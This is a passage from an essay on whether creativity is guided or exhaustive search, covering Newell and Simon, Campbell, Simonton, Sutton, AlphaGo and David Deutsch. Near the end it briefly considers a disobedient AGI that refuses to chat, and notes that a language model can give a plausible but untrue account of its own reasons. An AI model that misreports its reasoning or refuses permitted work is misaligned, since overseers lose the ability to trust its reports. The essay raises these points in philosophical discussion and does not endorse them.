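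In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported giving the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each and a few in 15 to 45 minutes. They estimated that the main exhaustive method they compared it with would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

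Their computer performed about 15,000 operations a second. A processor that performs three billion would finish a thousand years of that computer's work in less than two days, so enumeration could now prove some of these theorems. But even for the selective program, the time needed rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each extra step in the proof.

The program's success also depended on which theorems it had in memory. With all the earlier theorems, it found a one-step proof of Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds, but with only the axioms it failed. When the experimenters added one earlier theorem to the axioms as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. Newell and colleagues pointed out that hints and stepping stones help people in the same way.

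They concluded that the program was qualitatively like a human problem solver. They answered the standard objection, that two systems can do the same thing by different processes, by saying that nobody else had specified any other process that could do the job, apart from brute force. This is a reasonable argument for taking the theory seriously, but it's weak evidence about how people think. They had not fitted the program to human data, and a detailed comparison with human subjects was still under way. They had established that selective search can find proofs that most people would need some ingenuity to find.

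### From proofs to creative thinking

The next step was to extend the theory to creativity in general. Newell and Simon (1959), in *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, treated creative activity as a special kind of problem solving. They called problem solving creative to the extent that it met one or more of four conditions:

- The result is new and valuable, either to the thinker or to the culture.
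- The thinking is unconventional, so that the thinker has to modify or reject accepted ideas.
- It takes strong motivation and persistence.
- The problem was vague at first, so that part of the work was to formulate it.

Nothing on this list requires a different kind of process from the one that proves theorems. In Liu's (1996) summary, Simon and his associates described creative behaviour as a peculiar search.

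The fourth condition is the hardest for a program to meet, since the Logic Theorist received its problems in finished form. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon replied that the boundary between well-defined and vague problems is vague, and that he saw no reason to think machines would need new, as yet unknown techniques to handle the vague ones. His reply removes an argument against the theory, but it does not provide a program that formulates its own problems.

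In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) described symbol manipulation and heuristic search as two ideas with deep significance for how intelligence is achieved. They proposed that a machine that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence, and presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

### Blind variation

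In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell, working from the theory of knowledge, reached a similar account, which he called blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces variations without knowing which will work, tests them against some criterion, and keeps the ones that pass. Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament is a typical case, because a filament had to meet several requirements at once and most of the materials he tried failed at least one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* treats Campbell's process, the philosopher Karl Popper's trial and error, and Newell and Simon's "generate and test" as the same mechanism.

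Campbell used "blind" to mean that a thinker lacks good grounds for expecting a particular variation to succeed, not that variations are random. He later tried replacing the word with "unjustified". A chemist can know a great deal about which compounds are worth testing and still be blind in this sense about which one will cure the disease. *The Principle of Blind Variation* traces guidance itself back to blind search, arguing that people's expectations about what will solve a practical problem come from the remembered results of earlier trials.

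*Universal Selection Theory* reports Campbell's claim that the process is fundamental to all genuine increases in knowledge, but concedes that some versions of the claim may be true by definition. If "genuine" means that nobody could have foreseen the result, it follows that nobody foresaw it.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, Campbell's main successor, has tried to fix this by defining the terms. For Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, an idea has three properties, each between 0 and 1: the probability $p$ that the thinker produces it at the start, its final usefulness $u$, and how well the thinker knew that usefulness beforehand, $v$. Its creativity $c$ and its "sightedness" $s$ are

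$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v), \qquad s = p\,u\,v$$

An idea that is unlikely ($p = 0.1$), useful ($u = 0.9$) and backed by an informed hunch ($v = 0.5$) has a creativity of about 0.41 and a sightedness of 0.045. A routine idea with all three values at 0.9 has a creativity of 0.009 and a sightedness of 0.73, and a perfectly sighted idea has a creativity of zero.

Simonton argues in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that creativity is inversely related to sightedness. Better guidance would then appear to mean less creativity, which conflicts with the view that creativity is guided search. But much of the result follows from the definitions, since the formula for creativity contains $1-p$ and $1-v$ where the formula for sightedness contains $p$ and $v$. The formulas also measure what the thinker knew about one particular idea. Guidance can narrow a million candidates to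 a hundred without telling the thinker which of the hundred will work.

The theory remains controversial. Robert Sternberg, another prominent psychologist of creativity, compared it to a conventional religious faith. Simonton admits that he invited some of the criticism by equating "blind" with "random" in earlier work, which Campbell had never done.

### Exploring a space and changing it

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave this debate much of its vocabulary by distinguishing three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, meaning a style of thinking with its own rules, such as tonal music or chess. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of her examples of this kind is August Kekulé's proposal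 that the benzene molecule is a ring, at a time when chemists described such molecules as open chains.

Exploration fits guided search well. For example, chess players have been finding new openings for centuries under nearly the same rules. Transformation is harder to explain this way, because no search among open chains will reach a ring. A defender of guided search can answer that the rule "molecules are open chains" is one option among many, so Kekulé was searching a larger space that contained different rules. A search at this level needs a way to tell a good change of rules from a bad one before anyone has worked out its consequences. Kekulé could partly judge his change by the known facts about benzene.

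### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the most influential recent statement in favour of machine search, and people often cite it as an argument for brute force. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In Sutton's account, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from somebody who scaled up a simpler method.

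Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but others succeeded in 1997 with massive, deep search. He puts "brute force" in quotation marks and attributes the phrase to the losing side, who complained that people don't play chess that way. He writes that the same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and all of it proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. In Go, however, he gives equal credit to learning, because programs learned an evaluation function, which he calls a value function, by playing against themselves. His other examples, speech recognition and computer vision, are about statistics and learning and hardly involve search through a tree of options.

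Sutton groups search and learning together because both can use almost any amount of computation. With more computation, a search can look at more candidates and a learner can train on more examples. Neither has to be exhaustive. A learned value function is a form of guidance, but Sutton objects to people writing the guidance by hand. He wants researchers to build in only methods that can find good approximations for themselves, adding, "We want AI agents that can discover like we can".

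Sutton's argument from cheaper computation also fails for pure enumeration. If computers double in speed every two years, a program that enumerates every line of play, with 30 legal moves per turn, can search one half-move deeper about once a decade. At that rate, going from Deep Blue's 36 billion positions to Shannon's $10^{120}$ variations would take more than seven centuries. Extra computation produces the gains he describes only when a program can use it selectively.

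Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, thinks Sutton's essay leaves out the role of expert knowledge in computer chess. Deep Blue's evaluation used roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on such knowledge, and Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to it on 1997 hardware. He thinks the word "ultimately" weakens Sutton's thesis, because it could mean five years or a hundred, and in the meantime hybrids of knowledge and computation often win. He also cites factoring large numbers, where better algorithms designed by people have contributed far more than faster chips.

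In 2025 Sutton applied his lesson to large language models, which learn from huge quantities of human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argued that systems trained on human data were approaching a limit and that future ones should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Later that year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. An Econlib article from February 2026 credits Sutton with predicting that scale would work, but argues that people have moved from encoding intelligence directly to steering systems that learn. A follower of Sutton could accept this description of current practice and still expect machines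 to take over the steering too.

### Less search through better abstraction

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, draws a different lesson from chess, which is that people who are better at abstraction need to search less. She writes that computer players get much of their ability from looking ahead, while good human players do rather little of it. The human players instead recognise what kind of position they face and plan accordingly.

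A chessboard puzzle shows how much searching the right idea can save. Two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. A program that tries placements one at a time can work through an enormous number without success. But every domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, so no covering exists. Anyone who thinks of counting the colours can work this out without trying any more placements.

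Mitchell's point supports the claim that people beat brute force by having better guidance, but it also raises doubt about whether "search" is the right word for creativity. In the domino puzzle, the creative step was to think of colours, and hardly any search was left after that. Someone who believes that creativity is search has to say that finding the abstraction was also a search, through possible descriptions of the board. This is plausible for colours, which are a familiar feature of chessboards, but less obvious for an abstraction that nobody has used before.

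### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. Move 37 of the second game was a kind of move that players usually make closer to the edge of the board. Commentators were amazed. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move, and that AlphaGo was surely creative.

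AlphaGo chose its moves with two neural networks and a tree search. The policy network gave each legal move a prior probability $P$, based on what it had learned from human games. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. It had learned this from games that the program played against itself. The tree search worked much as AlphaZero's did later, and at each step it took the move with the highest value of

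$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, $N$ is the total number of tries across all moves from this position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. AlphaGo evaluated the position at the end of a line by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

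An example with invented numbers shows how AlphaGo can come to play an unlikely move. Let $c = 5$. A familiar move has a prior of 0.4 and leads to an even game, so its $Q$ is 0.5. A strange move has a prior of 0.001, and its $Q$ starts at 0 because the search has never tried it. After about 11,000 tries of the familiar move, the strange move's bonus reaches 0.52, just enough to overtake the familiar move, and the search tries it. If the resulting position gets an estimate of 0.6, the strange move's $Q$ rises to 0.6 and the search keeps returning to it. If the estimate stays high after the search considers the opponent's best replies, the strange move eventually collects the most tries and AlphaGo plays it.

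Silver reported that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, so the policy network alone would never have chosen it. The search considered the move despite its low prior, and the value network and simulated games then rated it highly. How much each component contributed to this move is inferred from how the program worked. In Simonton's terms, $p$ was 0.0001 and $u$ was high, and the program learned how good the move was only by examining it.

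Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, accept move 37 as an authentic creative discovery that originated in AlphaGo. They call it exploratory, in Boden's terms, because AlphaGo found a new possibility within Go but could not have changed the game. Walczak, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, objects that AlphaGo could test its idea only because Go, like chess, has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas nobody can simulate whether an audience will laugh at a joke.

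### Where the guidance comes from

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that search explains creativity. On this view, if a program finds a brilliant move among hundreds because a network guided the search and evaluated the results, the creativity lies in the network, and the search only keeps track of the options. Calling creativity "search with good guidance" would then leave the guidance unexplained, just as calling a good novel "typing with good choice of keys" leaves out how the writer chose them.

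This objection is hard to answer when people write the guidance. The Logic Theorist's rules came from Newell, Shaw and Simon, and AlphaGo's policy network was first trained on human games. But AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, was stronger and, like AlphaZero, started from random play and used no human games. Budd and Scarfe describe the training as a loop. The network makes a quick guess about a position, the search improves on the guess, and training adjusts the network to match the improved version. The next search starts from better guesses and so produces better results. They add that AlphaZero plays far worse with the search switched off, so the network never absorbs everything the search contributes.

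Self-play closely matches Campbell's account of where knowledge comes from. The program's first trials were blind, and what it retained from them guides its later search. This answers the objection that a person must have supplied the creativity, at least for knowledge of Go or chess. People did supply the learning method, the rules and a verifier, and the program would have had nothing to learn from without them.

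Guidance learned this way can also be narrower than it looks. In 2022 researchers led by Adam Gleave trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program even stronger than AlphaGo, and it won 97% of the time. It played Go badly but won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. KataGo's developers then trained their program against such tricks, but the attacks still worked 17.5% of the time. Human experts learned to use them too. Budd and Scarfe also cite the philosopher Marta Halina, who points out that AlphaGo can't play even mild variants of Go without retraining. They argue that Magnus Carlsen could adapt to a changed rule of chess at once. If a person's creativity is guided search, the guidance works even where the person has never searched before, and self-play has not produced guidance that does this.

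### The no-free-lunch theorem

The "no free lunch" theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, appears to show that no guidance could work on every problem. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, any two search procedures that never check the same candidate twice perform equally well. Even the cleverest search therefore does no better, on average, than going through the candidates in order.

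Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, which gives eight arrangements. A player who opens two boxes will find at least one coin in six of the eight, whichever boxes she picks and even if she chooses the second after seeing inside the first. No strategy does better than another, because the contents of one box are unrelated to the contents of the others. Now suppose that exactly two neighbouring boxes contain coins. The middle box is then always full, so a player who knows the pattern finds a coin on her first try every time, while a player who starts at the left end fails half the time on hers.

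The theorem proves that guidance must contain information about the kind of problem being solved. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet used it to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design, gets better at making improvements, and soon far surpasses people. He reasoned that if no method beats chance across all possible problems, then intelligence is always specialised for some class of problems, and there is no all-purpose intelligence for a machine to keep increasing.

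Aaronson, in *Quickies*, was "profoundly annoyed" and called the theorem trivial, since it shows only that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He thought it useless for finding the limits of AI. He saw some valuable criticisms elsewhere in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, and he found Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as the near-certainty of enthusiasts on the other side.

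Aaronson is right about the theorem. Chollet's premise that an intelligence is specialised for a class of problems is true, but that class can be very large. The theorem averages over all assignments of scores, and almost all of these are patternless tables that nobody needs to solve. Chemistry, engineering, chess and the design of better searches all have regularities that a search can exploit. A machine that specialised in problems with regularities could surpass people at all of them without contradicting the theorem.

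## The case that creativity is not the search of a given space

Campbell's followers count Popper's trial and error as a kind of search. The physicist David Deutsch also starts from Popper, but he thinks that people who create something new are not choosing from a set of candidates that a programmer could have defined beforehand. On this view, a machine could search such a set forever without becoming intelligent in the way people are.

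Deutsch made his case in "Creative Blocks", an essay for Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) put online in shortened form. He holds that AGI must be possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as anyone likes. So some program would think as people do, and it is somewhere on the list that Levin's search works through. But Deutsch denies that anybody could find it there, or write the test that picks it out.

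### Conjecture and criticism

Popper thought it was impossible for scientists to work the way many people suppose they do, by collecting observations and then generalising from them. He once told an audience to observe, and then waited. Nobody can follow that instruction without knowing what to observe and why. Deutsch brings up the story in *The Deutsch Files I*, a January 2024 interview with the investor Naval Ravikant and the podcaster Brett Hall.

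In Popper's account, people start from a problem, guess at an explanation, and then look for flaws in it, by argument as well as by experiment. An explanation that survives this criticism is still a guess. Deutsch adds that criticism takes as much creativity as conjecture, since somebody has to invent the argument or experiment that exposes the flaw. A generate-and-test loop with a fixed test does not invent new criticisms.

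Deutsch illustrates the trouble with generalising by recalling that for thousands of consecutive days he saw calendars on which the year began with 19. When it began with 20 he wasn't surprised, because he knew how calendars work. This is a weak example. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a forum thread about the essay, one commenter replies that a program shown every year from 1900 to 1999 could detect that a 9 rolls over to 0 and raises the digit to its left. The commenter also complains that Deutsch discusses induction at length without mentioning Solomonoff, whose method would take such a pattern into account.

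Popper's other claim is a stronger objection to exhaustive search. He held that there is no criterion of truth, meaning that no procedure can establish that a theory is true, or even probably true. Newton's theory of gravity passed almost every test for two centuries and turned out to be wrong. A chess program can recognise checkmate with certainty, but a physicist has no equivalent way to recognise a true theory. A machine that listed every possible theory of gravity could discard those that contradict the observations, but it would still have infinitely many left.

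Deutsch himself chooses among the survivors by asking which of them explain. An explanation, in his sense, is an account of what is there and why it behaves as it does, and a good one is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. The ancient Greeks attributed winter to the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could substitute another god with another grievance and still account for winter. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, doesn't allow such substitutions. It also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, which the ancient Greeks had no way of observing. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, wanted AI researchers to learn from this ability of scientific theories to predict things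 nobody has yet seen.

A defender of enumeration can instead favour the shortest programs that fit the data, as Solomonoff's prior does. This is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but it is less clear that anyone could learn that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons from the shortest program that predicts them.

### Narrowing what a program can consider

Deutsch writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's attention more tightly to branches likely to lead to its goal. He thinks this is the right approach for chess but not for AGI. A person playing chess can decide halfway through to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one. She can also borrow an idea from another hobby, invent a new game, or refuse to play. A chess program can't have such ideas because,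 Deutsch argues, its designers made it play well by removing the capacity for them.

Deutsch exaggerates when he says "every improvement." For a couple of decades the less selective chess programs won, and much of their progress came from faster hardware. But none of that progress enabled a program to think about anything except chess, so the exaggeration weakens his argument only slightly.

People also narrow their attention, far more than machines do, which is a more awkward fact for Deutsch. He says in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022) that a chess computer considers billions of possibilities and a human player a few hundred. To keep his argument, he has to separate what a thinker considers at one moment from what it could ever consider. The human player looks at few moves, but no thought is permanently out of her reach, whereas AlphaZero can only ever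 choose among the 4,672 outputs that its designers gave it for chess.

Deutsch's objection to narrowing the space of ideas applies to guided search with a fixed goal, but not to the crudest form of brute force. A machine that lists every string or every program excludes nothing, so it meets his demand that the whole space stay open. He therefore needs a separate argument against enumeration, and he makes one about Darwin.

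### Goals that change along the way

Any search, exhaustive or guided, needs a criterion for success. Deutsch replies that goals are ideas like any other, and that people create and revise them while they search. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he contrasts mental arithmetic, which has a well-defined objective, with gardening. A gardener has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and works it out while gardening. She might plant a hedge for privacy, notice that it attracts birds, and end up designing the whole garden around them. A program that scored the result against her first plan would count it as a failure.

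"Creative Blocks" applies the same idea to dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Suppose a programmer wants a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter. Programmers usually specify a program by describing its acceptable outputs. But if she could list the acceptable explanations, she would have created them already, and none would be new. Popper had argued similarly that nobody can predict future knowledge.

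A commenter in the forum thread found this baffling and objected that nobody has to list the answers. One program can generate hypotheses at random, and another can work out what they imply, compare that with the data and propose experiments. This would be very slow, but not impossible.

The commenter is right about a large class of problems. Anyone can check that two numbers multiply to 8,633 without knowing beforehand that they are 89 and 97, so describing a solution doesn't require having one. Deutsch's argument about specification fails wherever a verifier exists. For dark matter he can still appeal to Popper, because the proposed program would check only agreement with the data, and many worthless hypotheses would pass. Another commenter, more sympathetic to Deutsch, adds a practical difficulty. A search through explanations needs some way to tell which half-formed ones are close to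 a good explanation, and nobody knows how to provide it.

An essay posted to an online forum in 2022 compares reality to a chessboard with infinitely many squares and new pieces. The new pieces are a bigger problem for exhaustive search than the infinite squares. Enumeration can already handle an infinite list of strings, but new pieces change the value of the old ones. For example, no sensible evaluation of germanium in 1900 could have accounted for its later use in transistors.

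### Finding *On the Origin of Species*

Deutsch told Naval that the space of all possible hundred-page books includes *On the Origin of Species*, in which Charles Darwin set out evolution by natural selection. But Darwin didn't find it by searching that space, and Deutsch thinks nobody could. With 30 symbols and 2,000 characters per page, there are more than $10^{295{,}000}$ such books, and Darwin's actual book is several times longer than a hundred pages. Deutsch cites a problem about monkeys typing Shakespeare in Charles Kittel's textbook *Thermal Physics*, which explains what physicists mean by "never", and says monkeys could never do it in that sense.

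Even if the search produced the right book, someone would have to recognize it. "Natural" and "selection" were ordinary words before Darwin gave them a new meaning. Once people had grasped that meaning, someone could state the solution to an ancient problem in a paragraph. There are far fewer possible 300-character paragraphs than possible books, but about $10^{443}$ is still too many to search. And a reader in 1850 who came across that paragraph in a heap of random text might have made nothing of it, because she would have had to supply the new meaning herself. To pick out Darwin's book from all the equally fluent books with a subtle mistake in them, she would have had to check the argument against what people knew about breeding, fossils and the distribution of species, which is a good part of what Darwin spent twenty years doing.

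Deutsch doesn't think that a search by small improvements would work either. In a follow-up interview, Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he compares human ideas with biological evolution, in which changes are small and every intermediate organism must survive. Evolution never produced a defence against asteroids, because big impacts are millions of years apart and the beginnings of a defence would give no advantage in between. An aircraft designer, by contrast, can wonder whether the tailplane should be a single piece, and an engineer can criticise the idea before anyone builds it. Changing the old tail into the new one by tiny modifications would probably require a series of aircraft that don't fly.

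Enumeration can cross gaps of this kind because it can reach the new tailplane without passing through the failures in between. It fails because there are too many candidates to try. Deutsch argues that explanations avoid both problems, though he admits that nobody knows how people come up with them.

Defenders of guided search have a good reply in the history of the same idea. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, and both men credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Deutsch himself says that people, including Darwin's grandfather Erasmus, had been groping for the idea for a century. If two naturalists reached the same idea from similar clues, something guided them to it, and the example gives no reason why a program couldn't use the same clues. The example does rule out blind search through books, but few researchers would defend that as a practical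 method.

### Gödel's theorem and the trouble with definitions

Deutsch's most ambitious argument is that creativity cannot be defined. He told Naval that if somebody defined it, they could set up a formal system to match, and a machine that met the definition could never produce anything outside that system. For example, he says, a machine that worked only from Peano's axioms, the standard basis for whole-number arithmetic, could never produce Gödel's 1931 theorem. The theorem implies that these axioms, if they are consistent, cannot prove every true statement about numbers. Deutsch thinks Gödel had to step outside the system and explain it to see this.

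Taken literally, the example is wrong. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers that Peano's axioms can handle. The axioms can't prove that they are consistent, but they can prove that if they are, some statement can be neither proved nor disproved from them. A British Museum search through all the consequences of the axioms would therefore eventually print a coded version of Gödel's theorem. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had a machine check a proof of the theorem line by line.

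The printout would be a very long statement about whole numbers, among a huge number of true but pointless ones. Someone would still have to see that the numbers in it stand for proofs. Read this way, the example makes the same point as Darwin's book and no longer shows that a formal system confines anything.

This argument is also in tension with Deutsch's own view that an AGI is a program. A program is a complete formal description of what a machine will do, so if meeting a formal definition is a kind of confinement, its code confines an AGI, as would any program that imitated a human brain. Deutsch partly answers this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He allows that an AGI could be fully deterministic, and requires only that nobody could prove from its starting state what it will never think without running it. That requirement seems sensible, but it doesn't distinguish creative programs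 from others. Nobody would call a program that lists everything provable in arithmetic creative, yet no general method can work out which statements it will never list.

### "Creativity is just search"

Near the end of the 2019 essay, Deutsch grants that trying to understand something is a search "in the broadest sense", through more ideas than anyone could ever check one by one. But he rejects the idea that anyone could fix the objective beforehand or close off most of the space.

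This brings his view close to that of his critics. The commenter who wanted random hypotheses also wrote that "Creativity is just search", possibly guided by experience of similar problems. He pointed out that chess beginners consider many moves, most of them terrible, while grandmasters seem to rely more on memory. He took the no-free-lunch theorem to mean that a search can improve only by learning from past problems.

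The replies he got were mostly about the word "just". One person answered that this was like saying dark matter is just physics, which is correct but doesn't help, since physicists can't explain it yet. Another said that defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms isn't very useful. Deutsch says much the same to Naval about the claim that creativity is just mixing old ideas. People are made only of atoms, but a description in terms of atoms won't explain why Manhattan has skyscrapers.

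Deutsch thinks AGI research lacks a philosophical theory of how people create explanations, and that programmers can't begin without one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, answered him in 2012 in "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet". Goertzel agreed that AGI was possible but saw no need to wait for a breakthrough in philosophy. He blamed weak hardware, scarce funding, and the difficulty of getting separate components, such as memory and reasoning, to work together in one system.

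Hardware and funding have grown enormously since then, and AI systems have become far more capable, roughly as one would expect from Goertzel's diagnosis. Deutsch doesn't accept this as progress towards AGI. He told Sana that large language models are very useful and let him write perhaps twice as fast, but that they are going in "almost the opposite" direction. To settle the matter, he and Goertzel would need to agree on what progress would look like.

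### Testing for something that nobody can define

One objection is that Deutsch has made his position impossible to refute. If creativity has no definition, he can deny that anything a machine does is creative. In the first interview, Brett Hall suggested to him that a future ChatGPT that refused to chat might be an AGI, and that its developers would throw it away as a failed program. Deutsch agreed, asking "how could you test it?" A disobedient program can look the same from outside as a broken one.

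He is just as doubtful about the existing tests. The Turing test needs a judge who can already think, so a developer can't automate it. He also sees no reason to think that a program is closer to being a person if it keeps a judge guessing for longer. A test of disobedience would be a paradox, because a program would be obeying by taking it. He concludes that AGI developers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

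The complaint is still too hasty. People recognise many things they can't define, such as good jokes, and Deutsch expects that we will know an AGI when we see one. But this sort of judgement can shift whenever a machine does something impressive. Some of his evidence against chatbots is also out of date. He told Naval about an image generator that drew Plato shirtless and couldn't be prompted to draw him clothed again. That was a fair criticism of the software of the time, but it is weak evidence about systems built since.

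Deutsch has named results that would change his mind. In the same conversation, he said he would be wrong if chatbots proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. He predicted that they wouldn't prove it "or anything like it", though they might do amazing things while trying. AI systems have since produced new mathematics, so whether his prediction holds now depends largely on what counts as "anything like it".

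The test also fits oddly with the rest of his theory. Finding a formal proof is the clearest example of a problem with fixed rules, a fixed goal and a reliable verifier. If the hypothesis has a proof from the standard axioms, the British Museum algorithm would eventually find it. A chatbot that found one would have guided its search extraordinarily well, but it needn't have chosen or revised a goal of its own, the ability Deutsch says matters most.

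In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a later test that comes closer to that. He asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had arrived at the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He said that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story.

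A language model can give a plausible account of its reasons whether or not it is true, so a judge would want to compare the account with a record of what the model did, and especially with what anyone had asked it to do. Deutsch may not be waiting for such a machine anyway. When Sana asked him what would be a sign of progress, he said it would be a book or paper with a theory of what general intelligence is, not something in a machine, and that he wanted to see that more than the AGI itself.

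## How many possibilities there are, and how many a computer can check

Deutsch objects to searching for Darwin's book partly because there are too many possible books. Waiting for faster computers helps surprisingly little when every extra step multiplies the number of candidates.

A computer that can examine $C$ positions, with $b$ legal moves in each, can search every line of play to a depth of $\log C / \log b$ half-moves. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position, by a common estimate, so a computer a thousand times faster can search about 1.9 half-moves deeper, or roughly one more move for each player. Another thousandfold speedup adds the same depth again. Perfect alpha-beta pruning would double the gain to about four half-moves, but depth would still grow only with the logarithm of computing power.

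### How rare the good candidates are

The size of a space matters less if many of the candidates in it are good. Ventura and Brown therefore look at density,

$$d = \frac{|G|}{|B|}$$

where $|B|$ is the number of candidates and $|G|$ is the number of good ones. (Here $d$ stands for density, not depth.) A machine that picks candidates at random needs $1/d$ tries on average.

Their easiest case is three-letter English words. Of the $26^3 = 17{,}576$ three-letter strings, 1,340 are in the Scrabble dictionary, so $d$ is about 7.6%. Random typing produces a word about once in 13 tries, and the chance of failing 50 times in a row is 2%. A program that tries the strings in alphabetical order, starting at "aaa", finds its first word, "aah", on its eighth try.

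They misapply the idea to tic-tac-toe. Of the 765 positions, 94 are finished games that the first player has won or drawn, so they conclude that a first player who moves at random has a 12% chance of at least a draw, whatever the opponent does. But most of the 765 positions are unfinished games, and a real game doesn't end at a position picked at random from the list. If both players move at random, the first player avoids losing about 71% of the time. Density is the chance that a random pick from the list is good, which can be very different from the chance that a series of random choices ends well.

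Ventura and Brown's hardest case comes from "The Library of Babel", a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that holds every possible 410-page book. Each page has 40 lines of 80 characters, so a book has 1,312,000 characters. With 26 letters, a space, a comma and a full stop, there are $29^{1{,}312{,}000}$ books, or about $10^{1{,}918{,}666}$. They generously count a book as good if it contains only English words, in any order. They treat every word as five letters long. Of the $26^5$ possible five-letter strings, 12,972 are words, which they round to one in a thousand. With 20 words per sentence and 10,933 sentences per book, the density of good books is $10^{-655{,}980}$.

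This calculation leaves out the spaces between words and uses 26 symbols where the library has 29. A five-letter word and the space after it fill six characters. Of the $29^6$ ways to fill those characters, only 12,972 are a word followed by a space. A book has room for about 218,667 such words, which makes the density about $10^{-1{,}019{,}000}$. Words of mixed lengths would raise the density somewhat. The conclusion still holds, since good books are even rarer than calculated.

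The number of good books does not by itself show how hard it is to find one. About $10^{899{,}000}$ books in the library consist entirely of five-letter words, but a reader who picked books at random would never find one of them.

### The largest possible computer

Quantum mechanics limits the number of elementary operations any system can perform per second, in proportion to its energy. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter in the observable universe and calculated that it could have performed at most about $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{90}$ bits since the Big Bang. He estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers people had built by about 2001 had performed a total of around $10^{31}$ operations.

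If this universe-sized computer could write and check a string of text in a single operation, it could check every string of up to 82 characters, which is about one line of a book in Borges's library. Each book has 16,400 lines. Lloyd's figure is a rough estimate, but even if it were a million times too low, the computer could check strings only four characters longer. It could just about list Shannon's $10^{120}$ chess variations, but would have no operations left to work out who won. A single step of AIXI*tl* with 1,000-bit programs would be far beyond it.

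Waiting longer would not help much either. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so any computer can draw on only a limited region of it. *Universal Limits on Computation* finds that the amount of future computing is therefore also finite, and comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past.

### Quantum search

People often suppose that a quantum computer could search this many candidates by trying them all at once. Aaronson notes in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that many popular articles have encouraged this belief.

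A quantum computer can hold a combination of all $N$ candidates, but reading it out yields only one, at random. Each candidate has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the chance of reading out that candidate. Every amplitude starts at $1/\sqrt{N}$. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a procedure that runs the verifier once per round, at first adding about $2/\sqrt{N}$ to the right candidate's amplitude each time. After about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$ rounds, that amplitude is close to 1 and the computer almost certainly reads out the solution. The *Bibliographic guide to the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information* compares this with the $N/2$ steps an ordinary computer needs for an even chance of finding it. With a million candidates, that is about 785 steps instead of 500,000.

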